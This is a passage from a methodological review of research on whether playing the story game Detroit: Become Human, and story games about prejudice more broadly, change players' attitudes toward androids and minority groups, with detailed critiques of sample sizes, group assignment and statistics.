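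*Moral Minds in Gaming* covers far more players but has no data on individuals, because Holl and Melzer used the game's worldwide choice statistics. Holl (2019) had planned for coders to record which character makes each decision, whether it affects humans or androids, whether there is a time limit, and what kind of moral concern is at stake. Holl and Melzer classified 73.21% of the decisions as morally relevant, and harm and authority came up especially often. Players tended to behave morally and did so more often under time pressure and when nonhuman characters were involved.

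Players' choices don't show that they care more about androids than about humans. The writers decided which scenes have androids in them, and they made many of the androids innocent and many of the humans vicious. A player can be kind to Kara and unkind to Todd without holding any special view of machines. To isolate the effect of humanness, researchers would need two versions of the same scene that differ only in whether the victim is a human or an android.

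The effect of time pressure fits the idea that players act on moral intuitions they already have, since a player in a hurry has little time to plan. But decisions in games can be quick anyway. In *(A)morally Demanding Game?* (Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney, 2019), 115 undergraduates played a game built for research, and their moral decisions took between four and six seconds and were mostly prosocial. The designers of *Detroit* also chose which decisions to put a timer on, and they may have picked emergencies in which the right answer is obvious.

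In *To Kill or Not to Kill*, Holl, Steffgen and Melzer (2022) tried to change how people played *Detroit* in a laboratory experiment. *Kill or Spare* describes the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The 101 participants played four chapters for about 55 minutes, with up to 13 moral decisions. Before playing, some read a text that presented their character as moral, others read one that presented the character as immoral, and a control group read neither. Holl and Melzer had predicted that the immoral character would lead to more immoral choices. The results come from their poster, also called *To Kill or Not to Kill*.

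| Description of the character | Participants | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 39 | 69.9% |
| Immoral | 42 | 69.7% |
| None | 20 | 67.5% |

Describing the character as moral or immoral made no detectable difference. The groups were small, so the data are compatible with a true gap of roughly seven percentage points in either direction, but they rule out a large effect of the description. This is weak evidence against the Proteus effect, because everyone played the same androids and the effect of a short text may have worn off over 45 minutes of watching Connor. A proper test would compare people who play an android with people who play a human in the same story.

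Individual players took the moral option anywhere from 22% to 100% of the time. All of them played the same chapters, so the differences must come largely from the players, whether from their morals or from their reasons for playing. Players also chose the moral option more often under time pressure (72.1% of the time) than without it (65.5%). According to the poster, this comparison is only quasi-experimental, because the timed and untimed decisions were different decisions.

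### Telling expression from change

Suppose 70 out of 100 players refuse to shoot Kamski's android. If those 70 already thought it was wrong to shoot a pleading, humanlike machine before playing, the game didn't change their minds. Others may have made the same choice because they thought it would lead to a better ending, or because they had already seen what happens when they shoot the android on a previous run.

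A choice to shoot is just as hard to interpret. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used scenes from *Detroit* to test the moral decisions of AI models, and it scores shooting as the less harmful option because the information it yields could protect humans from deviants. A player who shoots might care a great deal about androids and still care more about the people in danger.

Their results also show how much a choice can depend on the scene. They asked 12 models about dilemmas in short texts, 118 times each. When a human life was at stake, every model sacrificed an android to save it at least 94% of the time. In a version of Kamski's offer, where the model itself had to kill another android for information needed to keep humans safe, seven of the 12 refused more often than not. The same models, without any retraining, made different choices in the two dilemmas. Human players could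 likewise treat an android harshly in an early chapter and spare one later because the scenes differ, even if their attitudes haven't changed.

The best test is a randomized experiment that measures attitudes outside the game, before and after play. If players' choices only express morals they already hold, their first answers should predict those choices and shift no more than the comparison group's. If the game changes minds, *Detroit* players should shift more, and some of the shift should come from people who were indifferent to machines at the start. Such experiments are rare. Ryan, Formosa and colleagues, in *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, describe experimental work on moral engagement in games as scarce, partly because such engagement is hard to measure.

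Researchers could also use the Kamski scene as the test. A random half of the participants would first play several hours as Kara, while the other half played something unrelated. Everyone would then get the same briefing and decision. If the Kara group spared the android more often, that would show that the earlier hours affected later choices in the game, but not that they affected anyone's view of real machines.

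Testing whether the act of sparing changes the player is harder, because researchers would need to influence the choice without dictating it. The character descriptions could have done this if they had worked, and a timer might. Suppose researchers modified the game to give a random half of players a time limit in the Kamski scene, and this raised the share who spared the android by seven percentage points, about the gap between timed and untimed decisions in the laboratory. Suppose also that sparing the android makes a player more sympathetic to androids by half a standard deviation, and that the timer has no other effect on sympathy. The two groups would then differ by an average of 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 standard deviations. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting that difference would take about 13,000 people in each group.

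A choice can both express a player's existing attitude and change it. Someone who vaguely feels that it would be wrong to shoot the android may refuse, notice that they refused, and come away with a firmer opinion. A strong link between players' earlier attitudes and their choices in the game would therefore not rule out persuasion.

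## Experiments in which people played as an android

Boch's doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *From Pixels to Principles* (2025), describes what appear to be the only two experiments that measured attitudes toward machines after people played as an android. Boch and five colleagues also reported the experiments in *Playing with Morality*, a paper that was under review when she submitted the dissertation in March 2025 and doesn't seem to have been published in a journal since. One experiment involved 35 students in Ireland, and the other involved 50 volunteers at a university in England. All of the participants played *Detroit* as Kara.

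### Five questions, asked twice

The researchers randomly assigned the Irish students to two groups and asked for their opinions before and after play, which avoids the main problems with surveys of fans. Each student played two of Kara's chapters, which took 15 to 35 minutes. For 18 students, one of the two was a chapter in which Kara confronts the question of machine consciousness. The other 17 played a different chapter in its place. The paper doesn't name the chapters.

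The questions came from a survey that Quantic Dream had built into the game. The researchers picked five of its 13 items and gave two points for "yes", one for "don't know" and none for "no". They reversed the scoring for the question about technology as a threat, so that a higher score always meant a friendlier view of machines.

| Question | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Would you let an android look after your children? | 0.54 | 1.11 |
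| Could machines become conscious one day? | 1.06 | 1.29 |
| Would you consider a relationship with a humanlike android? | no significant change | |
| Would you let a machine operate on you in an emergency? | no significant change | |
| Could technology become a threat to mankind? | no significant change | |

The change on childcare is large, about 0.7 standard deviations, and would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.001). The change on consciousness is smaller, with a *p*-value of 0.019. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers tested five questions, and five tests have up to a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. A common remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1% here. Only the childcare result meets this stricter threshold.

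The childcare question measures social acceptance, and the consciousness question measures mind perception, though only for machines that might exist one day. None of the five questions measures moral consideration. So even if the game caused both changes, the Irish study provides no evidence about how students think people should treat machines.

The three questions that showed no change are also less informative than they look. Boch and her colleagues note that most students already agreed to surgery by a machine, which left little room for agreement to increase. They also suspect that students took "relationship" to mean a romance, though the researchers also meant friendship.

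Because the questions come from the game, the students' answers can be compared with those of its wider audience. According to GamingPH's *Detroit Become Human Survey Results* (2018), 50% of the players who had answered by June 2018 would let an android look after their children, 24% wouldn't and 26% didn't know. On the researchers' scale, that is an average of 1.26. The students averaged 0.54 before play and 1.11 after half an hour of *Detroit*, which is close to the regular players' average. But like the fans in Lagrange's survey, those players chose the game themselves, and nobody asked them beforehand, so their answers can't show whether the game changed their opinions. Reviewers and YouTubers with early access gave almost the same answers on childcare, with 50% in favor and 22% against, according to CGMagazine's *In-game Survey Gives Glimpse at Acceptance to Robot Filled Future*, but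 they weren't asked beforehand either.

### The comparison group changed too

The best evidence that the story matters would be a bigger change among students who played the chapter about consciousness. On childcare, their average rose from 0.78 to 1.39, while the comparison group's rose from 0.29 to 0.82. Boch and her colleagues comment that the change seems greater in the consciousness-chapter group, but the rises of 0.61 and 0.53 differ by only 0.08 points. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published test statistics, runs from about −0.46 to 0.62. The data are compatible with the chapter having no effect on this answer, or a substantial one in either direction.

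The groups' starting points differed by 0.49, almost as much as either group changed. Random assignment produced that gap by chance, as it often will with 35 people. If the researchers had asked the childcare question only after play, the consciousness-chapter group would have looked far more favorable to androids, and a reader might have attributed the difference to the story.

The paper makes a stronger claim about consciousness itself. It reports that the average for the group with the consciousness chapter rose significantly, from 1.00 to 1.22, and concludes that only this group changed its mind. It doesn't give the comparison group's averages, but they can be calculated. Answers are scored in whole points, so an average of 1.06 across 35 students before play means 37 points in total. The consciousness-chapter group had 18, which leaves 19 for the comparison group. The same calculation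 works for the answers after play.

| Group | Points before | Points after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness chapter (18 students) | 18 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Other chapter (17 students) | 19 | 23 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Everyone (35 students) | 37 | 45 | 1.06 | 1.29 |

Both groups gained four points. Since the comparison group had one student fewer, its average actually rose slightly more, by 0.24 against 0.22.

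The same gain was significant in one group and not in the other because a paired *t*-test divides a group's average change by its standard error, which grows when people change by different amounts. In the consciousness-chapter group, the published statistics fit only one pattern, in which four students each moved up one step, such as from "no" to "don't know", and 14 gave the same answer as before. This gives a *t* of 2.2 and a *p*-value of 0.042. The comparison group's changes varied more. Perhaps six students moved up a step and two moved down, or perhaps two moved up two steps, from "no" to "yes". Either way, *t* is about 1.5 and *p* is about 0.16.

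Testing the chapter's effect requires comparing the two changes with each other, which neither test does. The difference between them is −0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.38. So the study provides no evidence that the chapter made students more likely to believe in machine consciousness.

*Detroit* may have raised the scores in both groups. All 35 students had spent time as Kara, a caring android in a house with a child, which could easily make android childcare seem less strange. But answering the same questions twice within about an hour could also have raised the scores. Someone who had never considered whether machines could be conscious might say "don't know", think about it during the game and settle on "yes". The researchers turned the first questionnaire face down so that students couldn't look at their earlier answers, but five answers are easy to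 remember. Students could also have guessed that the study was looking for changed opinions about androids.

Students may also have understood "an android" differently on the second questionnaire, if they had first pictured a factory robot minding a toddler and now pictured Kara. The study had no group that played an unrelated game between the two questionnaires, which would have shown how much scores rise from repetition alone. It also had no group that played a human character in *Detroit*, which would have shown whether being the android matters. Its abstract still attributes the changes to playing "as an AI avatar".

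The consciousness-chapter group became more attached to Kara, rating their emotional connection with her at 3.74 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.05 in the comparison group. If attachment to a character drives attitude change, the consciousness-chapter group's attitudes should also have changed more. They changed only 0.08 points more on childcare and no more on consciousness. This is weak evidence against identification as the mechanism, though with 17 or 18 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

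### Meeting an android in virtual reality

The English study instead measured what people do when an android talks to them. The 50 volunteers at Edge Hill University first spent 15 minutes doing chores as Kara in the chapter "A New Home". Half then spent ten minutes playing "Stormy Night", in which Todd goes after Alice. The other half played "Fugitives", in which Kara and Alice are already on the run and need somewhere to sleep. Everyone then filled in questionnaires about Kara and about androids in general, mostly on scales from 0 to 100.

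Next, they put on a virtual-reality headset and met an android. Paradigm Shifters' *Human-Android Interactions in VR*, a page by developers describing what appears to be the same project, says audio designers helped create its androgynous voice. The android asked each volunteer where they came from and what they were studying, and had them choose how close to stand. It then gave them an imaginary £100 and asked how much of it they would let the android invest. Finally, it told them about a shipwreck in which a man and an android are struggling in the water. In one version, the android pushes the man in and he drowns. In the other, the man does this to the android. Volunteers judged whether the one who pushed was guilty of a crime, and whether the man had committed murder.

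The table gives the main differences between players of "Stormy Night" and players of "Fugitives". A positive *d* means a higher score after "Stormy Night". For the questionnaires, the researchers used one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction and so make it easier to reach significance. All *p*-values below are two-sided.

| Measure | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| **Kara** | | |
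| Would be upset if Kara died | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Emotional connection with Kara | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| **Androids in general** | | |
| Acceptable as platonic partners at home | 0.88 | < 0.01 |
| Would have sexual relations with one | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Acceptable as romantic partners | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Should look after children | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Could be friends of humans | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Should have autonomy | 0.23 | 0.43 |
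| Better treatment of androids | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Should have emotional capacity | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| **In virtual reality** | | |
| Money entrusted to the android | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Android is guilty of harming the man | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Man is guilty of harming the android | −0.09 | 0.76 |
| Man committed murder | −0.31 | 0.28 |

The minus signs in the last two rows come from the signs of the published test statistics. If the researchers coded all the dilemmas in the same direction, "Stormy Night" players were slightly less inclined to condemn the man, but chance could easily produce either difference.

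"Stormy Night" players were much more open to androids as partners but only somewhat more open to them as friends, although friendship would seem easier to accept. They didn't think that androids should have noticeably more autonomy or better treatment. Nor did they stand significantly closer to the virtual android, wave at it more or copy its gestures. Boch and her colleagues suggest that this was because the android looked mechanical and nothing like Kara. If so, the game's effects may not carry over to the machines people meet outside it, which don't look like Kara either.

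The study can't establish that trust was unaffected. The effect in the investment task (*d* = 0.32) is bigger than many that psychologists take seriously. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting it reliably would take about 156 people per group, and this study had 25. The money was also imaginary, so a player who would never trust an android with real savings could still be generous.

### More blame without more protection

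The drowning dilemmas were the closest that either experiment came to a moral question about androids. The results suggest that "Stormy Night" made players treat androids more as moral agents, who can be guilty, but not more as moral patients, whom others can wrong. If so, players could come to see androids as more humanlike without becoming kinder to them, since holding an android responsible for a death does not obviously benefit it.

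The chapter could plausibly have led to that result. In "Stormy Night", Kara breaks her programming and decides for herself, so players see an android that could have acted otherwise. It makes more sense to blame such a being than a vacuum cleaner. Boch and her colleagues suggest instead that players may have credited the android with moral reasoning and seen its decision to save itself as justified. This explanation fits the result badly, because people who think an act was justified would usually be less inclined to call it a crime.

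But the paper contrasts blame with protection on the basis of one significant result and two nonsignificant ones, the same mistake it made with consciousness. Every volunteer answered both versions, so the researchers could have tested whether the chapter affected judgments of the android more than judgments of the man. Assuming the answers to both versions were equally spread, the published figures imply that this difference would be significant only if the two sets of answers had a correlation of about 0.3 or more. The estimated effect on blame (*d* = 0.59) is also very imprecise, since with 25 people per group its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to well over 1.

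The question about the man may also be a poor measure of concern for androids. "Crime" and "murder" are legal terms, and no existing law treats the destruction of an android as murder. A volunteer might think the man did something terrible and still give the legally correct answer. Asking how wrong it was to push the android would have separated moral judgments from legal ones. The questionnaire item on how people should treat androids comes closer to measuring moral consideration, and the two groups differed by only 0.17 standard deviations on it.

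### Experienced players got the emotional chapter

A more basic problem with all these comparisons is that the researchers didn't assign the English volunteers at random. They asked how familiar each person was with *Detroit* and put the more experienced players in the "Stormy Night" group. The groups therefore differed both in the chapter they had just played and in their earlier experience with the game.

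Someone who has finished *Detroit* has spent many hours with Kara, and would probably be sadder if she died, regardless of which chapter they had just replayed. People who choose a long game about androids may also be more open to android partners before they play it. Participants didn't fill out a questionnaire before play, so there's no way to check or adjust for this.

In the Irish study, the four of 35 students who had played *Detroit* before rated their connection with Kara at 4.24 on average, against 3.30 for the rest, a gap of about one standard deviation. Boch and her colleagues treated this as no difference because the *p*-value was 0.054, but four people are far too few to show that experience doesn't matter. If anything, the result suggests that experienced players would feel closer to Kara, as the "Stormy Night" group did. The paper lists the small sample and the unfamiliar look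 of the virtual android as limitations of the English study, but not the assignment to groups.

The English study reports 33 comparisons between the groups, including eight measurements of how people spoke to the android, and doesn't correct for the number of tests. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain the results. If the groups were identical in every respect, one or two of the 33 comparisons should come out significant, but 12 did by the paper's own criteria. Many of the measures overlap, so these aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence. Preexisting differences between experienced and inexperienced players are a much better explanation, and correcting for the number of tests wouldn't account for them.

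The speech results show how hard such differences are to interpret. "Stormy Night" players spoke faster, used more syllables, paused more and had a less regular rhythm. Boch and her colleagues take this as a sign of deeper thought or greater emotional involvement, but the players could equally have been excited to talk about a game they knew. In any case, someone can speak haltingly to an android out of sympathy, suspicion or embarrassment, so the recordings are weak evidence of moral attitudes.

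Several statistics are also misprinted. The paper gives a *t* of −31.1 for platonic partners, but with 50 people, the reported *d* of 0.88 implies a *t* of about 3.1, so someone misplaced a decimal point. For androids in nursing, education and social work, it gives a *p*-value of 1.55, although a probability can't exceed 1. The other numbers imply 0.155. Most of these errors are easy to correct and change no conclusion, but one affects how a result is interpreted. The paper calls the difference in speech rhythm small, with a *d* of 0.037, but the accompanying *t* of 3.3 implies a *d* of about 1.

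### Do changes stay close to the story?

Boch and her colleagues conclude that the game changes attitudes only on the themes it covers. After playing as Kara, who looks after a child and struggles with her own awareness, students became more willing to let androids look after children and to believe in machine consciousness. Their opinions about surgery, which her chapters don't cover, stayed the same.

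The experiments don't support this theme-based hypothesis very well, although it is reasonable and would explain why a game might change one opinion about machines and not another. Scores on consciousness rose just as much in the group that hadn't played the chapter about it, and scores on surgery had little room to rise. In the English study, the largest differences in attitudes toward androids concerned love, sex and companionship, yet neither "Stormy Night" nor "Fugitives" gives Kara a romance. The difference on childcare, the theme that "Stormy Night" stresses most, was smaller and not statistically significant. The hypothesis might still be right if both groups had already warmed to android childcare during "A New Home", but that is a guess, because there are no answers from before play to compare.

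Researchers could directly test whether attitude change stays close to the story by giving some players a chapter about an android nurse and others a chapter about an android nanny, and asking everyone about both jobs before and after playing. If it does, each group's answers about the job in its own chapter should change more than the other group's answers about that job.

The paper's abstract is inconsistent with the summary elsewhere in Boch's dissertation. According to the abstract, attitudes shifted in particular areas, but play didn't lead to broad changes in beliefs about AI or in the moral agency that people ascribe to it. The summary describes the same two studies as showing more positive attitudes toward AI companions and a greater willingness to hold AI morally responsible, and it calls narrative games potentially "a powerful tool for shaping public perceptions of AI". It therefore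 presents as a main result a change in moral agency that the abstract denies. The summary reflects the significant drowning result, while the abstract gives more weight to the many measures that didn't change.

According to the paper's closing discussion, both studies found greater openness to androids as carers, but the English study found no significant difference on childcare. The discussion also plays down any effect on attitudes to android partners, although partner roles were the only ones with significant differences in the English study. The abstract is more cautious and more reliable, but even its claim of limited shifts goes beyond the evidence if "shifts" means changes caused by the story.

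### Other ways of putting people in a robot's place

Some experiments put people in a robot's position without giving them a story. In *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability*, Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues (2019) gave participants a headset that tracked their head movements and showed them the view from a robot's eyes. Afterwards, participants felt socially closer to that robot and found it more acceptable. This suggests that taking a robot's position can make people like it more even when it has no personality, no child to protect and no cruel owner. But the study concerns one physical robot that participants had just inhabited, and liking a robot is different from believing that it is wrong to harm it.

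The effect also seems to depend on how people enter the robot's body. *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence* reports that varying whether touch matched sight affected participants' sense of being in the robot's body, but had no significant effect on how much they liked the robot or how close they felt to it. The choice of robot mattered more, and participants liked one called Reeti better than one called iCub. So a stronger sense of inhabiting a robot doesn't reliably produce affection for it. This is a problem for the idea that playing as Kara changes attitudes merely because the player occupies her body, but less so for explanations based on her story.

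A role-play game for children is closer to *Detroit* because the players act through a robot. In *Play-Testing REMind* (2026), 18 children used it to practice standing up to bullying. Their confidence that they could defend a victim rose from 39.2 to 53.9, but this is an attitude toward themselves and other children. More relevantly, children who felt more empathy for a human character before the game also felt more for the robot avatar after it, with a correlation of 0.62. This would be expected if players bring their existing sympathies to a robot character, but it doesn't rule out that the game added to them.

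Invented species offer another comparison, because players can't have formed an opinion of them beforehand. For *Exploring the future*, researchers built a video game in which people had either good or bad encounters with aliens, and tested it with 44 people in a laboratory and 64 online. Those who had the good encounters rated the whole species more favorably, so players generalize from a few characters to a fictional group. The same could happen with the androids in *Detroit*. But the aliens exist only in the game, whereas the claim about *Detroit* requires players to carry their opinions of the game's androids over to actual machines.

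Liam Cross and Gray Atherton, two of Boch's co-authors, had already tested whether brief play changes attitudes toward real people. *Gendered violence and sexualized representations in video games* (Cross, Kaye and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 200 participants from the UK and Malaysia. Varying the enemies' gender, how revealing the characters' clothes were and how much agency the characters had made minimal difference to players' attitudes about gender. With an average of about 67 people per experiment, small effects could have gone unnoticed. People have also held their attitudes about gender longer and more firmly than most have held opinions of androids, so those attitudes may be harder to change in one sitting.

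## Story games and prejudice against groups of people

The two experiments with Kara can't settle whether story games change attitudes, because they were small and neither had a group that skipped the android story. Researchers have tested many more games about people, including members of groups that face prejudice. Their results help test the first premise, that story games change attitudes. Their relevance to androids depends on how much indifference to machines resembles prejudice against people.

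### The average effect

The broadest estimate comes from Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), in *Video games and attitude change*, a meta-analysis of 58 samples with 14,272 participants. The meta-analysis separates explicit attitudes, the opinions people give when asked, from implicit attitudes, automatic associations that researchers usually infer from reaction times. Games changed explicit attitudes by an average of *g* = 0.24, based on 101 results, and implicit attitudes by 0.36, based on only 18.

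The 0.24 is an average across very different studies. Researchers measured attitudes toward whatever topic their game depicted, so not every result concerns prejudice. They also used different comparison groups, some easier to outperform than others. A game about androids could have an effect much larger or smaller than 0.24.

Kolek and colleagues found that implicit attitudes changed more in studies where people played for longer, and where the game used stereotypes or gave players meaningful feedback on what they did. *Detroit* takes many hours and often gives such feedback. For example, Alice dies if Kara stands still. Boch's students played for about half an hour at most, so a full playthrough might affect players more than her experiments suggest. But these are comparisons between studies, and long games may differ from short ones in other ways, such as who agrees to play them.

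Games can also change attitudes for the worse. PsyPost's *watching violent black video game characters increases unconscious bias in white viewers* covers a study in which games increased prejudice. A game full of treacherous robots could likewise make players much more hostile to machines.

The quality of the underlying research is mixed. An experiment needs about 560 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.24, but the average sample in the meta-analysis was 246. *Addressing measurement and evidence quality idealizations in gaming research* (Ropovik, 2024) estimates that the median study had a 36% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The team judged 56% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. They also checked whether the published averages were arithmetically possible. If 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so 3.47 must be a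 mistake. Of the results they could check this way, 22% had an impossible average or standard deviation.

Publication bias seems to have had a negligible effect. The average barely changed when the team applied several statistical corrections for unpublished failures, and the significant results followed a pattern that selective reporting alone wouldn't produce. But these corrections don't help if most players guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, because published and unpublished studies will then both overestimate the effect.

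*Video Games, Prejudice, and Intercultural Competence*, a review of 24 controlled studies, found that games had the most consistent effects when people played together, interacted with a character from another group, or took on that character's role. The effects of biased content depended on how the game framed it morally. *Detroit* fits the description of the character-based games, so the evidence on prejudice against people at least comes from similar games.

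### A Roma teenager looks for a flat

The most impressive experiment is in *Seeing the World Through the Other's Eye* (Simonovits, Kézdi and Kardos, 2017), which tested an online game where the player is a young member of Hungary's Roma minority.

The game consists entirely of text, on about two dozen screens. The player's character grows up in children's homes, turns 18 and takes the train to Budapest with 210,000 forints. The character looks for a flat, buys groceries and then looks for a job. One landlady says the room is taken, an hour after discussing it on the phone. Another doubles the advertised rent. A shopkeeper says his 24-hour shop is closed, while a customer with lighter skin walks past and starts shopping.

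Simonovits and colleagues recruited 579 people, aged about 25, from a national study that had followed Hungarian pupils since 2006. That study had measured their prejudice in 2009, so the researchers could create two groups with similar starting attitudes without asking about Roma shortly before the game. They randomly assigned 292 people to play the game and 287 to a comparison group. Everyone answered questions about Roma on the day of the experiment and again about a month later.

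The table shows the differences between the groups, adjusted for background characteristics. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. Warmth is a rating from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of the game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Same day** | | |
| Prejudice against Roma | −0.26 standard deviations | −0.42 to −0.09 |
| **A month later** | | |
| Prejudice against Roma | −0.16 standard deviations | −0.34 to 0.02 |
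| Warmth toward Roma | 3.9 points | 0.4 to 7.4 |
| Warmth toward refugees | 5.7 points | 1.6 to 9.8 |
| Warmth toward homeless people | 1.3 points | −3.4 to 6.0 |
| Would vote for the far-right party Jobbik | −10.5 percentage points | −20.3 to −0.7 |

The same-day effect is close to the average in the meta-analysis. With fewer adjustments, it is about 0.3, which the researchers equate with half the gap in prejudice between voters of the far-right and center-right parties.

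The effect looks smaller after a month than on the first day, but the two measurements cover different people. On the first day, only those who had finished the game reached the questions. The follow-up went to everyone who had entered the study, and 29 of the 182 people in the game group who answered it had never started playing. After correcting for this, Simonovits and colleagues estimate a one-month effect of 0.25 among actual players, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.46, so the effect may have lasted fully or almost disappeared.

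The most striking result is the change in vote intention. Without adjustments, 43% of the comparison group favored Jobbik, against 33% of the game group. Vote intention is a good measure because it's less obviously connected to the game than a question about Roma, so players had less reason to adjust their answers. But it's hard to believe that a short text game would cut a party's support by nearly a quarter a month later when it made people only four points warmer toward Roma. The confidence interval runs from less than one percentage point to about 20, and the true effect is probably near the lower end. The researchers also added the vote question and the warmth ratings after registering their plan for the study, so these results are weaker evidence than the ones on prejudice.

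Players' warmer feelings toward refugees suggest that sympathy can spread from one group to another, which would support the idea that it could also spread to machines. Simonovits and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that sympathy spread to refugees but not to groups such as homeless people. The interval for the effect on feelings toward homeless people includes 5.7 points, the estimated effect for refugees, so the game may have improved feelings toward both groups equally.

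#### What the comparison leaves open

Both groups also played a game in which they guessed emotions from black-and-white photographs, but only after answering the questions about prejudice. The same-day comparison is therefore between people who had just played the Roma game and people who had played nothing. A pleasant mood is an unlikely explanation, since two players wrote that they had nearly cried. It is more plausible that players gave the answers they thought were expected, because after playing as a Roma teenager they could easily tell why they were being asked about Roma.

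Dropouts are a more serious problem. In the game group, 34% left before answering the first set of questions, compared with 9% of the comparison group. If the most prejudiced players got annoyed and quit, those who remained would look more tolerant even if the game had changed nobody. Simonovits and colleagues found that earlier prejudice didn't predict who dropped out on the first day, but reading ability did, which makes sense because the game involves a lot of reading. They also calculated a worst case, in which the extra people who left the game group would have been the most prejudiced. The same-day effect and the effect on prejudice after a month then disappear, and the effect on votes falls to about five percentage points. The worst case is unlikely, but a milder version of it could account for part of the result.

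The experiment also provides very little evidence about the effect of choice. Players read at the start that their destiny depends on their own choices, and they then make up to six decisions and toss a coin up to five times. But whichever of four flats they choose to visit first, they meet the same landlords in the same order. The effect could have come from the story alone, which experiments that compare games with passive versions can test.

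It is also unclear how the game worked. The researchers expected it to make players better at reading other people's emotions, but the two groups did about equally well on the photographs, guessing 66.9% and 64.7% correctly. About a fifth of the players who commented said they had taken the main character's perspective. Others called the game biased or said that Roma people were partly responsible for their own situation. *Investigating the Role of Adaptivity in Video Games for Attitude Change* acknowledges that it is still unclear how such effects come about in general.

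### A similar story that failed

Kardos, one of the game's creators, had earlier co-written *Gypsy Maze*, a role-playing book with a Roma adolescent as its hero. In *When the shoe does not fit*, Kende (2024) adapted the book for a pilot study in high schools and two experiments with university students, with 982 participants in total.

Kende expected the book to work best for people who habitually imagine how things look to others. People who rarely do this might blame the hero for his troubles, as some players of the online game had blamed the Roma. The first experiment's results matched this prediction. Strong perspective-takers expressed less prejudice after the book than similar people in the comparison groups, while weak perspective-takers expressed more than their counterparts.

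The second experiment was meant to confirm and explain the pattern, but this time the book reduced prejudice in neither group. The idea that such stories backfire for people who are poor at taking others' perspectives is based on one experiment whose result Kende couldn't replicate, so it is too early to predict that *Detroit* makes unsympathetic players more hostile to robots.

The book's failure to reduce prejudice is more informative. It has a similar hero and purpose to the online game, and its readers were young Hungarians, so a dependable effect should have shown up again. The format may matter, or dropouts may partly explain the online game's result. A real effect of around 0.24 would also produce these mixed results, because studies with a few hundred people often miss effects of that size.

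A more recent experiment used a better comparison. In *A Path Out* (2025), people played for 30 minutes as a Syrian refugee escaping the war, while a control group played a game with similar mechanics but an unrelated theme. The refugee group reported less prejudice and more empathy toward Syrian refugees than the control group. This suggests that the game's content made the difference, although only the refugee group could guess that the study was about refugees. Implicit attitudes shifted in the same direction, but not significantly, so some players may have changed their answers more than their feelings.

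So the first premise is probably true, at least for attitudes toward people. The typical change is small, and nobody can yet predict which games will produce it.

### What players take from invented groups

The groups in *Detroit* are fictional, so a game about Syrian refugees can't show whether players carry over opinions about imaginary characters to real groups. Two studies come closer to testing this.

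The contact hypothesis holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice, particularly when the two sides cooperate as equals. In *Virtual contact hypothesis*, Mulak and Winiewski (2021) surveyed 1,627 Polish gamers to find out whether meeting characters in games does the same. Two judges rated how positive the player's contact with various groups was in 44 popular games. The gamers said whether they would accept members of six real minorities as neighbors, colleagues and relatives by marriage.

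People whose favorite games offered better contact with real groups were more accepting. Each extra point of contact quality on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.13 points more acceptance on a four-point scale. For contact with fictional races, such as aliens or elves, the difference was only 0.02 points. The variety of fictional races in a game had no detectable link with acceptance.

This suggests that getting along with imaginary beings does little to improve people's views of real ones. But as Mulak and Winiewski acknowledge, prejudiced players may prefer games in which they fight minorities. The games were also a poor match for the question, because over 600 respondents named *League of Legends* or *Counter-Strike* as the game they played most, and both are competitive team games rather than stories. Only two of the 44 games had any Roma characters that a judge noticed, so the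 survey couldn't test whether players who meet Roma characters are more accepting of Roma neighbors.

In an experiment by Pech and Caspar (2022), participants played a game at home, either one about prejudice against minorities in a fictional society or a control game. They then came to a laboratory, where they could help two real people, one from their own group and one from an outgroup. The researchers recorded participants' brain activity while they saw these people in pain.

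Players of the control game showed a weaker brain response to the outsider's pain than to the pain of the person from their own group. They also showed a stronger signal of what Pech and Caspar interpret as mental conflict when they helped the outsider. Both differences were smaller among players of the game about the fictional society. Those players also felt more in control of their actions when they helped the outsider than when they didn't.

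If these results hold up, sympathy for invented minorities can affect how people respond to a real outsider. The claim about *Detroit* depends on this kind of effect carrying over from fiction to reality. But brain signals can be interpreted in several ways, and none of these measures shows that players helped the outsider more often. The real outsider was also a person, so the experiment gives no reason to think that playing would change how players respond to a robot.

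### From people to machines

The research on prejudice supports the claim about androids only through an argument by analogy:

1. Story games reduce prejudice against the human groups they depict.
2. Indifference to machines resembles prejudice in the ways that allow such games to work.
3. So story games about machines reduce indifference to machines.

The evidence for the first line is decent. The second is far more doubtful, and there are at least three reasons to reject it.

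#### Nobody doubts that Roma people can suffer

A player of the Hungarian game already knows that it hurts to be turned away from a flat because of one's skin colour. The game shows how often this happens and how it feels by the fourth attempt. A player who thinks machines feel nothing rejects a more basic premise of *Detroit*, that its androids can be hurt at all. About 35% of the players who commented on the Hungarian game's realism thought it exaggerated discrimination. They could in principle check this by finding out how landlords treat Roma tenants, but nobody can check in the same way whether an android like Kara would feel fear.

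When a story about an android becomes painful, players can also tell themselves that the character is only a machine. For that reason alone, story games would probably change attitudes toward androids less than attitudes toward human groups.

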